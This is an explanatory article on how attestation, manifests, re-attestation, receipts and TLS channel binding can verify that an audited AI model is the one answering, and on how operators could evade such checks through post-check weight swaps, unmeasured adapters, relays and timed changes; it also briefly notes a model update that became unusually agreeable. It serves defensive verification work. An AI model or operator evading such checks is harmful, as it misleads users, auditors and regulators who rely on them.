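# How an unaudited AI model could be served despite attestation, and which designs prevent it

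## What does attestation prove about the model that answered?

Remote attestation lets one computer show another which software it has loaded. As proof, the hardware signs a statement with a key that the computer's owner cannot read. Network operators want this proof before they let a laptop or router connect, and login systems use it to tell genuine fingerprint readers from imitations. Researchers now apply remote attestation to AI models that run on somebody else's machines.

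Suppose an auditor tests and approves a model M. The audited model is the exact set of weights (the numbers that training produced) and configuration that the auditor examined. Later, a user sends a question to a company (the operator) that claims to serve M. The operator controls the machines, and the user sees only the text that comes back. The operator may have reason to serve something else, since a smaller model costs less to run and a model with fewer restrictions may please some customers more. Substitution means answering with anything other than the audited model while claiming or implying that the audited model answered.

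Studying the answers is not enough to establish which model produced them. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026), which proposes a way to audit fine-tuning and inference on remote machines, notes that adversarial testing probes only known threat patterns and cannot establish whether the served model is the expected version. Attestation instead provides evidence about the machine. What that evidence proves about the model depends on what the machine measured, who checks the measurement, and what they compare it with.

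### How a machine proves what it loaded

The basic tool is the cryptographic hash, a function that turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length. Nobody can feasibly find two files with the same hash, or reconstruct a file from its hash. Changing a single weight therefore changes the hash, and an operator can publish the hash of a secret model without revealing the model.

A hash computed on an ordinary machine is weak evidence, because the operator could report any string instead. The computation therefore takes place in a trusted execution environment (TEE), a part of a processor that isolates running code and data from the machine's owner and operating system. Early TEEs such as Intel's SGX protected a single program. Later ones, such as AMD's SEV-SNP, Intel's TDX and Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, protect a whole virtual machine, so they can hold larger models.

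When a TEE starts, the hardware hashes what it loads to produce a measurement. This often happens in stages. Code in read-only memory hashes the program that starts the operating system, and that program hashes the operating system before running it. The hardware then signs the measurement, and the signed statement is the attestation. The hardware's manufacturer certifies the signing key. To check the attestation, someone compares the measurement with a reference value, which is the measurement an approved system would produce.

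An operator could still record a good attestation and replay it after changing the software. The checking party prevents this with a nonce, a fresh random number that the hardware must include in what it signs. A matching nonce shows that the signature is new, but the measurement may still be old. For example, a machine that started in March can sign its March measurement with a new nonce in October.

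*Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, supplies the usual vocabulary for attestation. The Internet Engineering Task Force published it as RFC 9334, an informational document, though people often call it a standard. It defines roles and messages but doesn't prescribe a protocol. The attester is the machine that produces evidence about itself. The verifier appraises that evidence against reference values, and the relying party acts on the verifier's result, for instance by sending or withholding a prompt. A reference value provider supplies the reference values, and an endorser, typically the manufacturer, vouches for the hardware.

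One organisation may hold several of these roles, and a user's own app can be both verifier and relying party. The attester can also send its evidence to an outside verifier and present the result to relying parties, or the relying party can forward the evidence to a verifier itself. These arrangements differ in whom the user has to trust. A user who relies on an outside verifier's result has to trust that verifier's honesty and its choice of reference values. The verifier is also distinct from the auditor, who examines the model's behaviour and may never see an attestation. Birkholz and colleagues have the relying party treat the attester as non-compliant until an authentic and satisfactory result arrives. A service that follows this rule fails closed, meaning it refuses to continue when a check fails.

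If every check passes, the relying party has evidence that a real TEE started up with the approved software, according to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026), a design for scoring funding applications with a private model. That evidence covers only the launch and the software, which may not include the weights.

### From the software to the weights

*Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a white paper by the security company Pattern Labs and the AI developer Anthropic, describes the program inside the TEE as a generic loader. The loader receives encrypted weights, decrypts them and runs them, and the same program can serve many models. Its measurement would therefore match the reference value whether it had loaded M or another model.

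The remedy is for the loader to hash the weights and add that hash to the signed statement. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) takes this approach. Its TEE hashes the base model together with an adapter (a small set of extra weights that modifies it) once at start-up, then reuses the digest in every later attestation. The hardware attests to the loader's code, and anyone who trusts that code can trust the hash it reports. That trust is only as sound as the review of the code, and the reviewer must also know that the running program was built from it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic therefore recommend reproducible builds, in which several parties compile the same source independently and compare the results.

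Large models run on graphics processors (GPUs), so attestation must cover the GPU too. In *PAL\*M*, Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026) built a system that attests operations on language models across an Intel TDX processor and an NVIDIA H100 GPU. The protected virtual machine does not trust the GPU until it obtains the GPU's own attestation, which confirms the expected firmware and mode. The combined evidence then covers both chips.

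A system can pass every attestation check without identifying the model that answered. In *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) attested a guardrail, a program that screens what an AI agent receives and produces. The TEE measures the guardrail and its wrapper, but not the developer's private agent, which is loaded afterwards. Each attestation includes a hash of the user's input and the agent's response. In simulated tampering, verification detected altered guardrail code in 10 of 10 trials, and altered attestations and altered responses in 100 of 100 trials each. However, the text came from GPT-5.1, which the agent reached through an outside interface. The measured code can fix which interface the agent calls and check that it is genuine, but it cannot check which weights the provider runs. Jin and colleagues leave the verifier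 to decide whether to trust that provider, and they warn against advertising the result as proof of safety.

### The chain of claims

For the user to conclude that M answered, four separate claims have to be true:

1. The audit concerned these weights.
2. This machine loaded them.
3. The machine still runs them.
4. This answer came from that machine.

Plain attestation supports only the claim that particular weights were loaded, and only if the signed statement includes a hash of them. To show that those weights were audited, there must also be a record, made by someone the user trusts, that links the same hash to an audit and its result. If the auditor's report gives only a product name, such as "version 4", the user can't match it to the hash in the attestation.

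Attestation alone cannot show that the machine still runs the same weights. Birkholz and colleagues concede that the attester's state may change immediately after it produces its evidence, so a freshness check can only shorten the interval in which a change could go unnoticed. In practice that interval can be long. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down*, a vendor's description of its own product, presents the attestation exchange as typically a one-time event at start-up, which is also why it adds no delay to individual requests. After start-up, any assurance about the weights depends on the isolation of the TEE and on what the measured code allows. If that code can accept new weights while running, loading them does not change the measurement.

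Two main tools support the claim about the answer's origin. Channel binding ties the attestation to the encrypted connection that carries the request, so the user's software will notice if the connection ends at a different machine. A receipt is a signed statement that ties one answer to its request and to the measured model that produced it. It can also leave less opportunity for later changes. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) tested a similar method, in which a security chip signed a statement containing a fresh nonce and the hash of a synthetic record of an agent's outcome. A substituted outcome then no longer matched the signature.

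A receipt shows that a particular answer came from a particular attested state. It does not prove that M would give the same answer again, because language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a third party who runs M on the same prompt cannot expect the same text. The receipt is still enough to detect substitution, provided that the measured code produced the answer and did not merely sign text from elsewhere. The signing hardware cannot distinguish these two cases, so someone has to read the code to find out which one applies.

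### Attestable Audits, a worked example

In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) tried to build the whole chain. They assume that the model provider will not hand over its weights, the auditor will not reveal its test questions (a provider who knew them could tune the model to pass), and the user trusts neither. They therefore bring the weights and tests together inside a TEE that neither the provider nor the auditor can look into.

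All three protocols start the same way. A TEE boots from a published software image, generates an encryption key pair, and attests to the image and the public key together. The other parties check the image's measurement and the hardware vendor's signature, then encrypt their material so that only this TEE can read it.

In the optional preparation protocol, the provider sends the full model M to the TEE, which quantizes it, storing each weight with fewer bits so that the model fits into less memory. The TEE hashes both versions, signs the two hashes together, and publishes the signed statement in a public log. Anyone can later see from the log that the quantized version derives from M.

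In the audit protocol, the provider loads the small version and the auditor loads test code and test data. The TEE runs the tests in a sandbox, so that malicious code in either package cannot tamper with the measurements, and produces a single aggregate result. According to the paper's text, the published attestation binds the model's hash, the hash of the tests and the result, but the printed algorithm signs only the two hashes. In an implementation that follows the printed algorithm, the signature would not cover the result, so someone could replace a bad score with a good one.

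In the inference protocol, a new TEE downloads the earlier attestations from the log and includes them in its own first attestation, so the user knows which audit applies before sending anything. The provider then loads the model, and the TEE hashes it and shuts down if the hash differs from the audited one. The user encrypts a prompt to the TEE's attested key, so only that TEE can decrypt it. The answer comes with a receipt that binds together the model's hash, the prompt, the answer and the audit result. The receipt has no separate entry for the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions to the model) or the settings that control randomness, so the user can know these only if they are in the measured image. In *Trusted Model Environment*, by contrast, the attestation of each inference explicitly covers the system prompt.

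The design does well against the four claims. The audit log covers the weights, the check at loading fails closed, and the receipt covers the answer. The interval between loading and answering is short because each user session gets a fresh TEE with empty memory that terminates afterwards. However, copying the model into each new TEE took up to two minutes in the prototype. Schnabl and colleagues left this delay out of their timings, and few chat services could accept it for every new user. They also left replay protection out of the published protocols, but say that a real implementation needs it.

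Attestation is weakest in linking the audited version to the deployed one. The protocol lets a provider have the quantized version audited and then deploy the full M, on the argument that the quantized version is a valid approximation of it. The attestation proves that the quantized version was derived from M, but whether the two behave alike has to be tested, and there is little evidence. In a separate comparison, versions at 2, 4 and 8 bits produced toxic text in 10, 12 and 11 of 500 trials, counts too small to reveal anything but a large difference. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, the 4-bit version in the TEE scored 51.4% and the 16-bit version on a GPU scored 58.9%, though the two runs also differed in how much text the model could take in. By the strict definition, the full M is not the audited model unless the auditor has also examined it or has expressly approved the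 pair.

The prototype ran Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, at 4 bits on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, with 500 prompts for each of three benchmarks: summarising news articles, MMLU, and responding to toxic messages. Nitro had no GPU, so the model ran on four ordinary processor cores and produced 1.84 tokens (word fragments) per second, against 202 on the GPU used for comparison. Schnabl and colleagues give the cost as 21.7 times that of GPU inference, but their price table lists $5.80 per 100,000 tokens inside the TEE and $0.12 on the GPU, a ratio of about 48. The 21.7 figure fits the $2.61 they measured on the same kind of processor without a TEE.

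Both numbers are out of date as estimates of attestation's overhead, because most of that overhead came from running without a GPU. Schnabl and colleagues expected a production version on suitable GPUs to reduce it to perhaps five times. Half a year later, *PAL\*M* reported less than 11% overhead for common operations on the Intel and NVIDIA hardware. NVIDIA claims that its newer Blackwell chips keep up to 98% of normal inference performance and extend protection across as many as eight GPUs, whereas the 2025 paper noted that multi-GPU support was missing. These are NVIDIA's benchmarks of its own product, but the academic result also shows much lower overhead.

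*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) reviewed the documentation of Amazon, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI in September 2026 and found that none of them offers inference in a TEE through the interface its customers use. Ansari estimates that this is two to three years away and attributes the delay to product decisions, since the technology exists. He estimates roughly five to ten years for signed certificates for each output. That looks pessimistic, because Jin and colleagues needed about 98 milliseconds to produce an attestation for one response and 5 milliseconds to verify it, so signing is hardly the bottleneck. The longer estimate follows Ansari's rule of taking the more conservative reading, and he found no production system that certifies the complete path from input and weights to output.

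### Deceived users and willing users

M. Ansari classifies adversaries by role as well as capability, and distinguishes a deployer who lies about which model is running from an adversarial user. In model substitution, who has to do the checking depends on which of them is the adversary.

A deceived user asks for the audited model and gets another. This user wants the check to work, so they have good reason to leave it on if their software has the reference value, a binding to the channel and a rule to send nothing when verification fails. The design problem is to make the check cover the answer the user receives.

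A willing user wants the unaudited model. This might be a member of the operator's staff or a large customer who has negotiated access to a version that refuses less. The operator misleads a regulator, the auditor, or a public that has heard that the company serves only audited models, but not this user. A check on the user's device won't help, because the user will ignore it or turn it off. Receipts also depend on the user's cooperation. In *Attestable Audits*, a user may give a regulator a receipt to prove that the audited model misbehaved, but a willing user has no reason to complain.

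When users are willing to use an unaudited model, the relying party has to be someone other than the user or the operator. That party needs completeness, meaning that the check covers every machine or answer, not only those the operator presents. Attestation is poorly suited to providing this on its own, because a signature from an approved service can prove that the service exists but cannot show that there is no unapproved one alongside it. One use of attestation listed by Birkholz and colleagues is a partial substitute. The model's owner releases the decryption key only to a machine that has passed attestation, which makes the owner the relying party regardless of what the customer wants. This does not constrain an operator that trained the model and keeps its own copy of the weights, because the operator is then also the owner.

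### Where the chain can break

Each known route to substitution leaves some of the evidence intact and breaks a particular claim:

- If the operator changes the model after the check, the claim that the machine still runs the audited weights fails. A change to an unmeasured part, such as an adapter or a system prompt, can make the audit irrelevant to the running system from the start.
- An answer from an unchecked machine breaks the claim that the answer came from the attested one, even though the attestation itself is genuine.
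- Selective routing breaks that same claim about the answer's origin, but only for chosen users or queries, so other people's tests keep passing.
- With a shadow deployment, a second and undeclared installation for privileged users, all four claims can remain true of the attested service. Completeness is what fails.
- A fallback path, the route a request takes when the attested service is full, down or unwilling to answer, breaks the claim about the answer's origin if an unattested model stands at the end of it.
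- A verifier who sides with the operator can accept the hash of weights that no auditor examined, which breaks the claim that the audit concerned these weights.
- Compromised hardware undermines the claim about loading and whatever rests on it, since, as Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (2026) notes, a valid signature looks the same after an attacker has extracted the key.

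## Can the model change after it was checked, or in a part that was not measured?

The model can change in both ways, because a measurement covers only certain files at a certain moment. An operator who later changes those files, or changes something that nobody hashed, can end up serving something other than the audited model. This can happen without a forged signature or bad intent, since operators routinely update their services.

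### Between the check and the answer

Programmers call the first problem a gap between time of check and time of use. A program checks an object and uses it later, assuming it has not changed. If anyone can alter the object in between, the check is not evidence of what the program used.

Every answer from an AI service comes after attestation and relies on that earlier check, which NVIDIA describes as typically a one-time event at start-up. In NVIDIA's design, the machine receives the model's decryption key only after passing attestation, so the weights become readable after the check. The GPU's own evidence doesn't identify the weights either. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a security analysis of NVIDIA's confidential computing mode, describes a report of 64 records, each with the hash of a component such as firmware or configuration. Once these match the approved values, the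 user can switch the GPU into its ready state, and the model arrives after that.

The operator may also update the weights weeks after start-up without restarting the machine, if the measured program accepts new files while it runs. Or someone may alter the weights in memory, which doesn't change the hash taken at start-up. According to Scripps News, the security company Eclypsium changed a model's answers in October 2026 by tampering with its weights on an NVIDIA platform, though the attack generally needed network access to one of the auxiliary processors that help run a data centre, and certain security settings had to be off. NVIDIA replied that the industry already knew of such scenarios and that strong memory access protections can block them. TEEs are meant to provide this kind of protection, so a verifier should confirm that the TEE mode is on.

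Li, Ma and Yan (2026), in *Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX*, measured the gap between checking a model's weights and using them. They ran Qwen3-0.6B, a small public language model, inside a TDX virtual machine and compared two ways of loading its weights. Both loaders read the weight file, hash it and compare the hash with the approved one. The first then passes the bytes it hashed to the inference software, while the second lets the inference software reopen the file by its path.

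Li and colleagues replaced the file after it had passed the hash check. All 180 outputs stayed the same with the first loader, but all 180 changed with the second, even though both loaders had run the same check with the same result. When they replaced the file before the check, the loaders rejected it in all 24 runs. The hash check worked every time, but with the second loader, the model no longer used the file that had been checked.

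### What the hash leaves out

The base weights are only one of the things that determine an answer. An adapter shows this most clearly, because the arithmetic is short. In the common kind that Li and colleagues used, an adapted layer computes

f(h) = W₀h + λB(Ah)

where h is the layer's input, W₀ is the base weights, A and B are the adapter's two small matrices, and λ is a number that sets how strongly the adapter acts. The hash of W₀ stays the same whatever A, B and λ are.

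Switching the adapter on or off changed all 144 outputs. Li and colleagues then left the adapter loaded but set λ to zero, and all 144 outputs matched those of the model without an adapter. A system that hashed the base weights and the adapter file but not λ would therefore report identical hashes for two models that behave differently.

The difference can be large. The adapter's task was to extract the details of hotel and restaurant bookings from conversations. On a GPU, the base model with the adapter got every detail right in 62% of 400 conversations. Without the adapter, but with three worked examples in its prompt, the same base model got every detail right in 14.25%. An auditor who tested only the base model would have learned little about the service customers received.

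*Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (Ristea and Mavroudis, 2026) includes in the configuration anything that may materially affect the behaviour under evaluation. Its list includes the weights, system prompts, retrieval (which looks up documents and adds them to the prompt), tools, safety filters, sampling settings, serving software and hardware.

Filters need checking too, because some of them write text. In *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, one language model checks the main model's answer for sensitive information and, if it finds any, a second pass rewrites the answer. The user then reads text that the main model did not produce. That design attests the checking and rewriting steps separately. A service that measured only its main model could change the rewriting model without changing any reported hash.

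### When a name stops identifying a system

Hosted models often change while keeping the same name. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, learned that it had become unusually agreeable, and withdrew the update within four days. Because the name stayed the same, users couldn't tell which version they were using, and researchers who had tested the model a few days earlier couldn't tell whether their findings still applied.

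Ristea and Mavroudis call the missing property referential stability. Their definition has three ingredients. The identifier i is a name, such as "gpt-4o". The resolution r is whatever mechanism leads from the name to an actual configuration. The context C is the set of occasions on which people rely on the name, for instance every request from any country in the year after an audit. If r(i; c) is the configuration that the name leads to on occasion c, then

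stable(r, i, C) holds when r(i; c) is the same configuration s for every c in C.

A name is stable if it leads to the same system every time, for everyone the claim is supposed to cover. The same name can be stable for one user during one afternoon but unstable for all users over a year. Ristea and Mavroudis call a safety claim "bound" if its name leads to some configuration and is stable over the context in which people will use the claim. An unbound claim may still be true of the system the auditor tested, but nobody can tell whether it applies to the system they are using now.

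They are mostly concerned with routine maintenance, which they distinguish from substitution because the provider regards the changed system as the same model. An auditor has no reason to accept that distinction. If the provider implies that the audited model is answering and it isn't, the user is equally misled whatever the provider's motive.

Ristea and Mavroudis tested the most detailed identifier that any provider offered, the system_fingerprint field in OpenAI's responses. OpenAI says the field identifies the backend configuration that served a request, and tells developers to treat a new value as a sign of a change. From 11 March to 10 May 2026, they collected 69,600 fingerprints, 11,600 for each of six model names. They sent the same prompt from the same account in batches of 100, with the temperature (the setting for randomness) at zero and the seed fixed, so any variation had to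 come from OpenAI.

No model name always returned the same fingerprint. The undated name gpt-4.1 returned 223 different fingerprints, and the most common appeared in 7.2% of responses. Dated names, which OpenAI documents as pinned snapshots, also varied. The most consistent, gpt-4o-2024-05-13, returned 37 fingerprints, and the most common appeared in 18.8% of responses.

This rules out the field as a stable identifier, but it doesn't show that OpenAI changed the weights. OpenAI hasn't published exactly what the value depends on, and different hardware or serving software might change it even if the model stayed the same. The definition also counts a name as unstable only when it leads to *materially* different configurations, which the study couldn't establish because it compared fingerprints rather than answers. The values do carry some information, since gpt-4o shared 121 of its 137 fingerprints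 with the August 2024 snapshot it pointed to, while two other snapshots shared none with any other name. The field seems to register many changes that wouldn't matter to an auditor, who can't use it to pick out the ones that do. OpenAI has since marked it as deprecated and leaves it out of its newer interface.

Ristea and Mavroudis propose attestation as one remedy. In their design, the provider commits to the weights and configuration when the TEE starts. A later change produces a different report only if something measures the system again, and a change to a component outside the commitment never does. They argue that attestation makes a name stable by construction because any change to the served configuration would produce a different report, but this does not hold in either case. The design has to deal with the two gaps separately.

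### Measure everything, then keep it still

The operator can include the whole configuration in the measurement by making a manifest, a list of every component with its hash. The loader checks each component against the manifest, and the signed statement includes a hash of the manifest. Li and colleagues' loader first requires the set of files to match the manifest exactly, so an extra file fails the check, as an altered one does. Their manifest includes the tokenizer, which splits text into the units that the model reads. Although the tokenizer is public, it has to be measured because a different one would change the model's input for the same text.

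A complete manifest slows routine work. Every edit to the system prompt changes the measurement, so someone has to approve a new reference value, and the scheme then depends on the approver's honesty. If the prompt changes weekly, there will be pressure to approve new values without reviewing them. Giving each component its own hash should help, because the verifier can see that only the prompt has changed and apply a lighter review than new weights would need.

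Li and colleagues have two ways to prevent changes after the measurement. Their first loader uses the same bytes that it hashed. Their other solution is a read-only image, which holds the application and its files and which the machine measures as it boots. On that image, the loader that reopens files was also safe. The two loaders gave identical outputs in all 144 comparisons, and the system blocked all 24 attempts by the service's own account to write to the files. The running service also rejects a second decryption key that would overwrite the loaded model. To update such a service, an operator has to boot a new image, with a new measurement.

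Neither method takes long at this scale. The loader that uses the hashed bytes took a median of 6.2 seconds and the other took 5.6, a difference within the noise. But the test used a model with 0.6 billion parameters on an ordinary processor. A large model spread over several GPUs passes through more software between the hash and the computation, and each step needs the same care.

### How often to check again

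A read-only image prevents changes to the model only if the measured code enforces read-only access and has no exploitable bug. Repeating attestation while the service runs (re-attestation) limits the damage if either condition fails.

The limit is easy to calculate. Suppose that a service gives ten answers a second and that a verifier demands a new measurement every T seconds. A lasting change will meet a check within T seconds, so at most 10T answers can come from the altered model before the check fails. A temporary change is harder to catch. If it lasts L seconds, with L shorter than T, and begins at a moment unrelated to the schedule, the chance that a check falls within it is L/T. For a change that lasts one minute, this gives:

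| Time between checks | Answers given between checks | Chance of catching a one-minute change |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 25,920,000 | 0.002% |
| 1 day | 864,000 | 0.07% |
| 1 hour | 36,000 | 1.7% |
| 5 minutes | 3,000 | 20% |
| 1 minute | 600 | 100% |

The last column is optimistic for a fixed timetable, because an operator who knows the timetable can time a change to fall between checks. The verifier can prevent this by checking at random times. If checks then come every five minutes on average, a 15-minute change escapes detection with probability e⁻³, or about 5%. Random timing loses the fixed timetable's firm limit on how long a change can go undetected, unless the verifier also sets a maximum gap between checks.

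All of this assumes that the machine measures itself again, since signing the start-up hash again doesn't shorten the exposure. *PDRIMA* (2025), a design for the TEE in ARM processors, sets a maximum interval between measurements. Once that interval has passed, the system re-measures the component the next time another program calls it. If the new hash matches the baseline, the call goes ahead and the timer restarts. If not, the system either blocks the call or raises an alert without stopping it, depending on the policy.

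PDRIMA rehashes only the static parts of a program, since the rest changes in normal operation. This works well for model weights, which should never change while the model is serving, but much less well for the model's working memory, which changes with every conversation.

Almost all of the added time comes from hashing the model. *Evidence-Bound Gateway-Path Provenance for Third-Party LLM Inference* (2026) tested a gateway, running in one of Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, that passes requests on to an outside model. Verifying the gateway's attestation, which happens once per session, took under 5 milliseconds in 95% of cases, while a typical request took more than three seconds. *Trusted Model Environment* needed 58 to 65 seconds to hash models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, which is why that design hashes them only once. If the hash were repeated every five minutes, the system would spend about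 a fifth of its time hashing. If hashing time grew in proportion to model size, a model fifty times larger would take most of an hour to hash, unless the hashing ran in parallel.

*AttestLLM* (2025) avoids this overhead by checking only a sample of the model's layers. It is designed for models that run on a user's own device, with the weights outside the TEE. A trusted timer inside the TEE triggers a check each time the model has generated a set number of tokens. The TEE picks a few layers at random, so an attacker can't know in advance which ones to leave intact. If no response comes in time, the TEE stops the program.

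Checking a sample of layers catches the replacement of a whole model quickly but can take longer to catch a small edit. In a simplified example, a model has 32 layers and each check covers four of them. If someone replaced the whole model, every layer would change and the first check would catch it. If they altered only one layer, a single check would miss it with probability 28/32, or 87.5%. Ten independent checks would all miss it with probability 26%, and twenty with probability 7%. With a check every 50 tokens, twenty checks take 1,000 tokens, or several paragraphs of text.

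### Withholding the key

Re-attestation catches a change after some answers have already gone out. Releasing the decryption key only to an approved machine applies the check before any answers are sent. In Li and colleagues' design, the key's owner releases it only if all four requirements are met: a valid hardware signature, an acceptable platform, an approved application, and evidence tied to the current connection. In one test they booted a modified program that still reported its old name, and in another they changed the boot settings. The measurements failed to match in both cases, the owner did not release the key, and no user's prompt was sent.

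The key also limits which adapter the machine can load. Li and colleagues encrypt the adapter together with its identity in a way that makes tampering detectable. An operator without the key can't prepare a different adapter that the service would accept.

However, key release also checks the machine at only a single moment. The owner can't take the key back from a machine that changes afterwards, so the method depends on the restrictions that prevent changes to the running system. An owner could require the machine to discard the key at every re-attestation and receive it again only if it passes, but this works only if the owner can trust the measured code to discard the key.

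### A receipt for every answer

Receipts provide evidence about an individual answer rather than about the machine, and they can cover things that a start-up measurement can't, such as the documents retrieved for one question. What a receipt proves depends on what it records.

*AEX* (2026) proposes adding signed receipts to the ordinary responses of AI services. It records the user's request separately from the effective request, the one that reaches the model, and adds receipts for any transformation of the request or the output. A user could then see that the prompt was changed before it reached the model. The paper acknowledges that a receipt shows only that a trusted issuer signed this relation between request and output. If the issuer is the operator, the receipt is a promise that people can later hold against the operator, and evidence about the weights has to come from elsewhere.

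*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* describes a system that loads the system prompt and scoring rubric from sealed storage inside the TEE, joins them to the applicant's submission, and puts one hash of the combined text into the signed record. The hash identifies the exact text given to the model. But it changes with every submission, so an applicant who doesn't know the prompt can't tell from two records whether the prompt has changed. A separate hash of the prompt would show a change without revealing the text. *Trusted Model Environment* similarly assumes that the prompt's owner publishes a commitment (a hash fixed in advance) for verifiers to compare.

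In that system's question-answering test, a hardware signature for each receipt added only 0.07% to 0.13% to the running time. The TEE can instead create its own signing key, have the hardware attest that key once, and sign every later receipt with it, which added 0.003% to 0.005%.

Neither kind of signature involves measuring the model again. The model's hash is computed at start-up, so a receipt is good evidence only if the weights have stayed in protected memory under code that can't replace them. If they haven't, every later receipt will still carry the audited model's hash.

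The same limit applies to the output-binding experiment in *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence*. The experiment used a software emulation of a Trusted Platform Module, a security chip with registers that accumulate measurements. One register held a stand-in for the model's hash, and the emulated chip's signature covered the registers, the nonce and the outcome. In four tests, a simple verifier accepted the correct state with a fresh nonce, flagged a mismatch when the model's register held a different value, treated an old signature under a new nonce as expired, and rejected a forged outcome presented with a valid signature.

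The experiment shows that the protocol can distinguish these cases. It provides no evidence about real hardware because it used none, and flaws in real security chips are a separate risk. The verifier also didn't check a manufacturer's certificates. The most important limitation for detecting a change after the check is that the experiment never hashed an actual model. It simulated a swapped model by writing a different value into the register, so the verifier could detect the change. If someone had swapped real weights after the measurement, the register would have kept its old value and the verifier would have accepted the signature.

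Output binding also does not let a third party reproduce a randomly sampled answer. To allow this, *Hardware-rooted attestation* suggests measuring the decoding settings and the state of the random number generator too. Even that may not be enough, because chips that add numbers in parallel can add them in a different order, and rounding then changes the result.

*EigenAI* (2026) tries to remove this obstacle by fixing the software container, GPU type, driver, decoding policy and random seed for each request, so that a rerun should produce identical bytes. The operator signs a receipt that contains a model identifier and hashes of the request and output, and hardware evidence is optional. Someone who doubts the receipt therefore has to rerun the model, which requires access to the weights.

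## Can a user check one machine and be answered by another?

Yes, this can happen unless something ties the attestation to the connection that carries the user's question. An attestation is a signed message, and its signature stays valid no matter who delivers it. So a user's app can accept a genuine attestation from a machine that runs the audited model while the app's encrypted connection ends at a different machine. Read-only images and repeated measurements don't prevent this, because nothing on the attested machine has changed.

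The operator is well placed to cause this mismatch because its load balancers already route traffic between users and machines, and it may own both an attested machine running M and a cheaper one running another model. A nonce shows the user that a real TEE has just signed the evidence, but not that the user is connected to that TEE.

### What channel binding has to guarantee

Most encrypted connections on the internet use TLS (Transport Layer Security). A TLS connection starts with a handshake, in which the client (here the user's app) and the server exchange public values and use them to compute a shared secret. Someone watching the traffic can't compute it. Both sides then derive keys from the shared secret and a running hash of their messages. The handshake keys protect the rest of the handshake, and the application keys protect everything after it, including the user's question and the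 model's answer.

The client can't tell from the shared secret who is at the other end. Normally the server proves its identity with a certificate, in which a trusted authority vouches for the server's public key, and by signing the handshake with the matching private key. Attested TLS adds evidence from a TEE. *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* (Sardar, Moustafa and Aura, 2026) analyses two designs in which this evidence replaces the certificate and the server signs with its own short-lived key.

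Channel binding has to guarantee that the machine described in the evidence holds the other end of the connection. Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet (2026), in *Intra-handshake.fail (CVE-2026-33697)*, turn this into a condition on keys:

If a client accepts evidence that the attested machine issued, the client's connection has the same key as the connection for which the machine issued that evidence.

The strength of the guarantee depends on which key x and y stand for. They stand for the shared secret at level 1, the client's handshake key at level 2, and the client's application key at level 3. The guarantee at each level implies those at the levels below. A user who wants to know where their question is going needs level 3, because the application key encrypts the question.

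### Replay, diversion and relay

Evidence can fail to match the connection in three ways. One is replay, in which someone presents old evidence again. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes this flaw in Meta's Private Processing, which runs AI features such as message summaries inside TEEs, before its launch. The evidence contained no timestamp and no random value from the client. An attacker who compromised one TEE once could have kept its evidence and TLS keys and used them indefinitely on a server elsewhere. Meta fixed this by including in every attestation the random number that the client sends at the start of a TLS handshake.

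In a diversion attack, the client reaches a different server from the one it intended. *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* reports such attacks on Intel's RA-TLS, which prepares the attestation evidence before the handshake, and on a draft standard that produces it during the handshake. Both designs had replaced the usual proof of the server's identity with proof of what software it runs.

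A user diverted to a second machine still gets answers from M if that machine is sound and its measurement includes the same weights. Apple's Private Cloud Compute relies on this kind of equivalence. According to the security blog Unmitigated Risk, devices communicate with any node whose attested measurements match a public log. The danger is that the second machine's hardware may be compromised. Meta now publishes the identities of its authorised hosts in an external log, so a client can reject an unknown chip, provided it trusts whoever compiled the list.

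In a relay, the attestation evidence comes from one machine, but the user's connection ends at another. The second machine can run any model, including an unaudited one, because nobody has measured it.

### Seven bindings, none sufficient

Many designs attest during the handshake, so that the client has the evidence before it sends any data. The TEE can include a short value of its choice in the signed evidence, and the binding between the evidence and the connection depends on that value. Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet modelled seven choices of this value in ProVerif, a tool that assumes the cryptography is perfect and looks for any sequence of messages that violates a stated property. Their adversary controls the network and may also learn the server's short-lived private key.

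Sardar (2026), in *Intra-handshake Attestation Considered Harmful*, gives these results:

| Value included in the evidence | Highest level reached |
|---|---|
| Client's TLS nonce | None |
| Separate attestation nonce from the client | None |
| Early exporter (a value computed from the client's opening message) | 1 |
| Server's public key | None |
| Attestation nonce and early exporter | 1 |
| Attestation nonce and server's public key | None |
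| Attestation nonce, server's public key and early exporter | 1 |
| The researchers' own proposal | 2 |

None of them reached level 3, because the evidence is sent before the application key can be computed. The key depends on a hash of every message up to the one that ends the server's part of the handshake, including the earlier message that contains the evidence. If the evidence included a value computed from the key, it would have to contain something that depends on the evidence itself.

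This rules out the direct route to level 3 but not an indirect one. Sardar writes that level 3 "may not be possible" during the handshake without additional assumptions, and seven failures and one partial success don't support a stronger claim. The models also cover only connections in which only the server authenticates itself and the two sides don't already share a key.

Evidence that contains only a nonce does not identify any connection, so the binding fails even if every key stays secret. If the evidence includes the server's public key, the binding holds until someone outside the TEE obtains the matching private key.

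### Advisories, an archive and a withdrawn draft

The researchers first reported the flaw to a vendor, Cocos AI, in October 2025. *TLS and TEEs*, by Miladinovic, Djukic and Oina, describes Cocos AI as a platform that uses attested TLS to connect users to an agent inside a protected virtual machine. Cocos AI published an advisory in March 2026, and the flaw received the number CVE-2026-33697 in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities.

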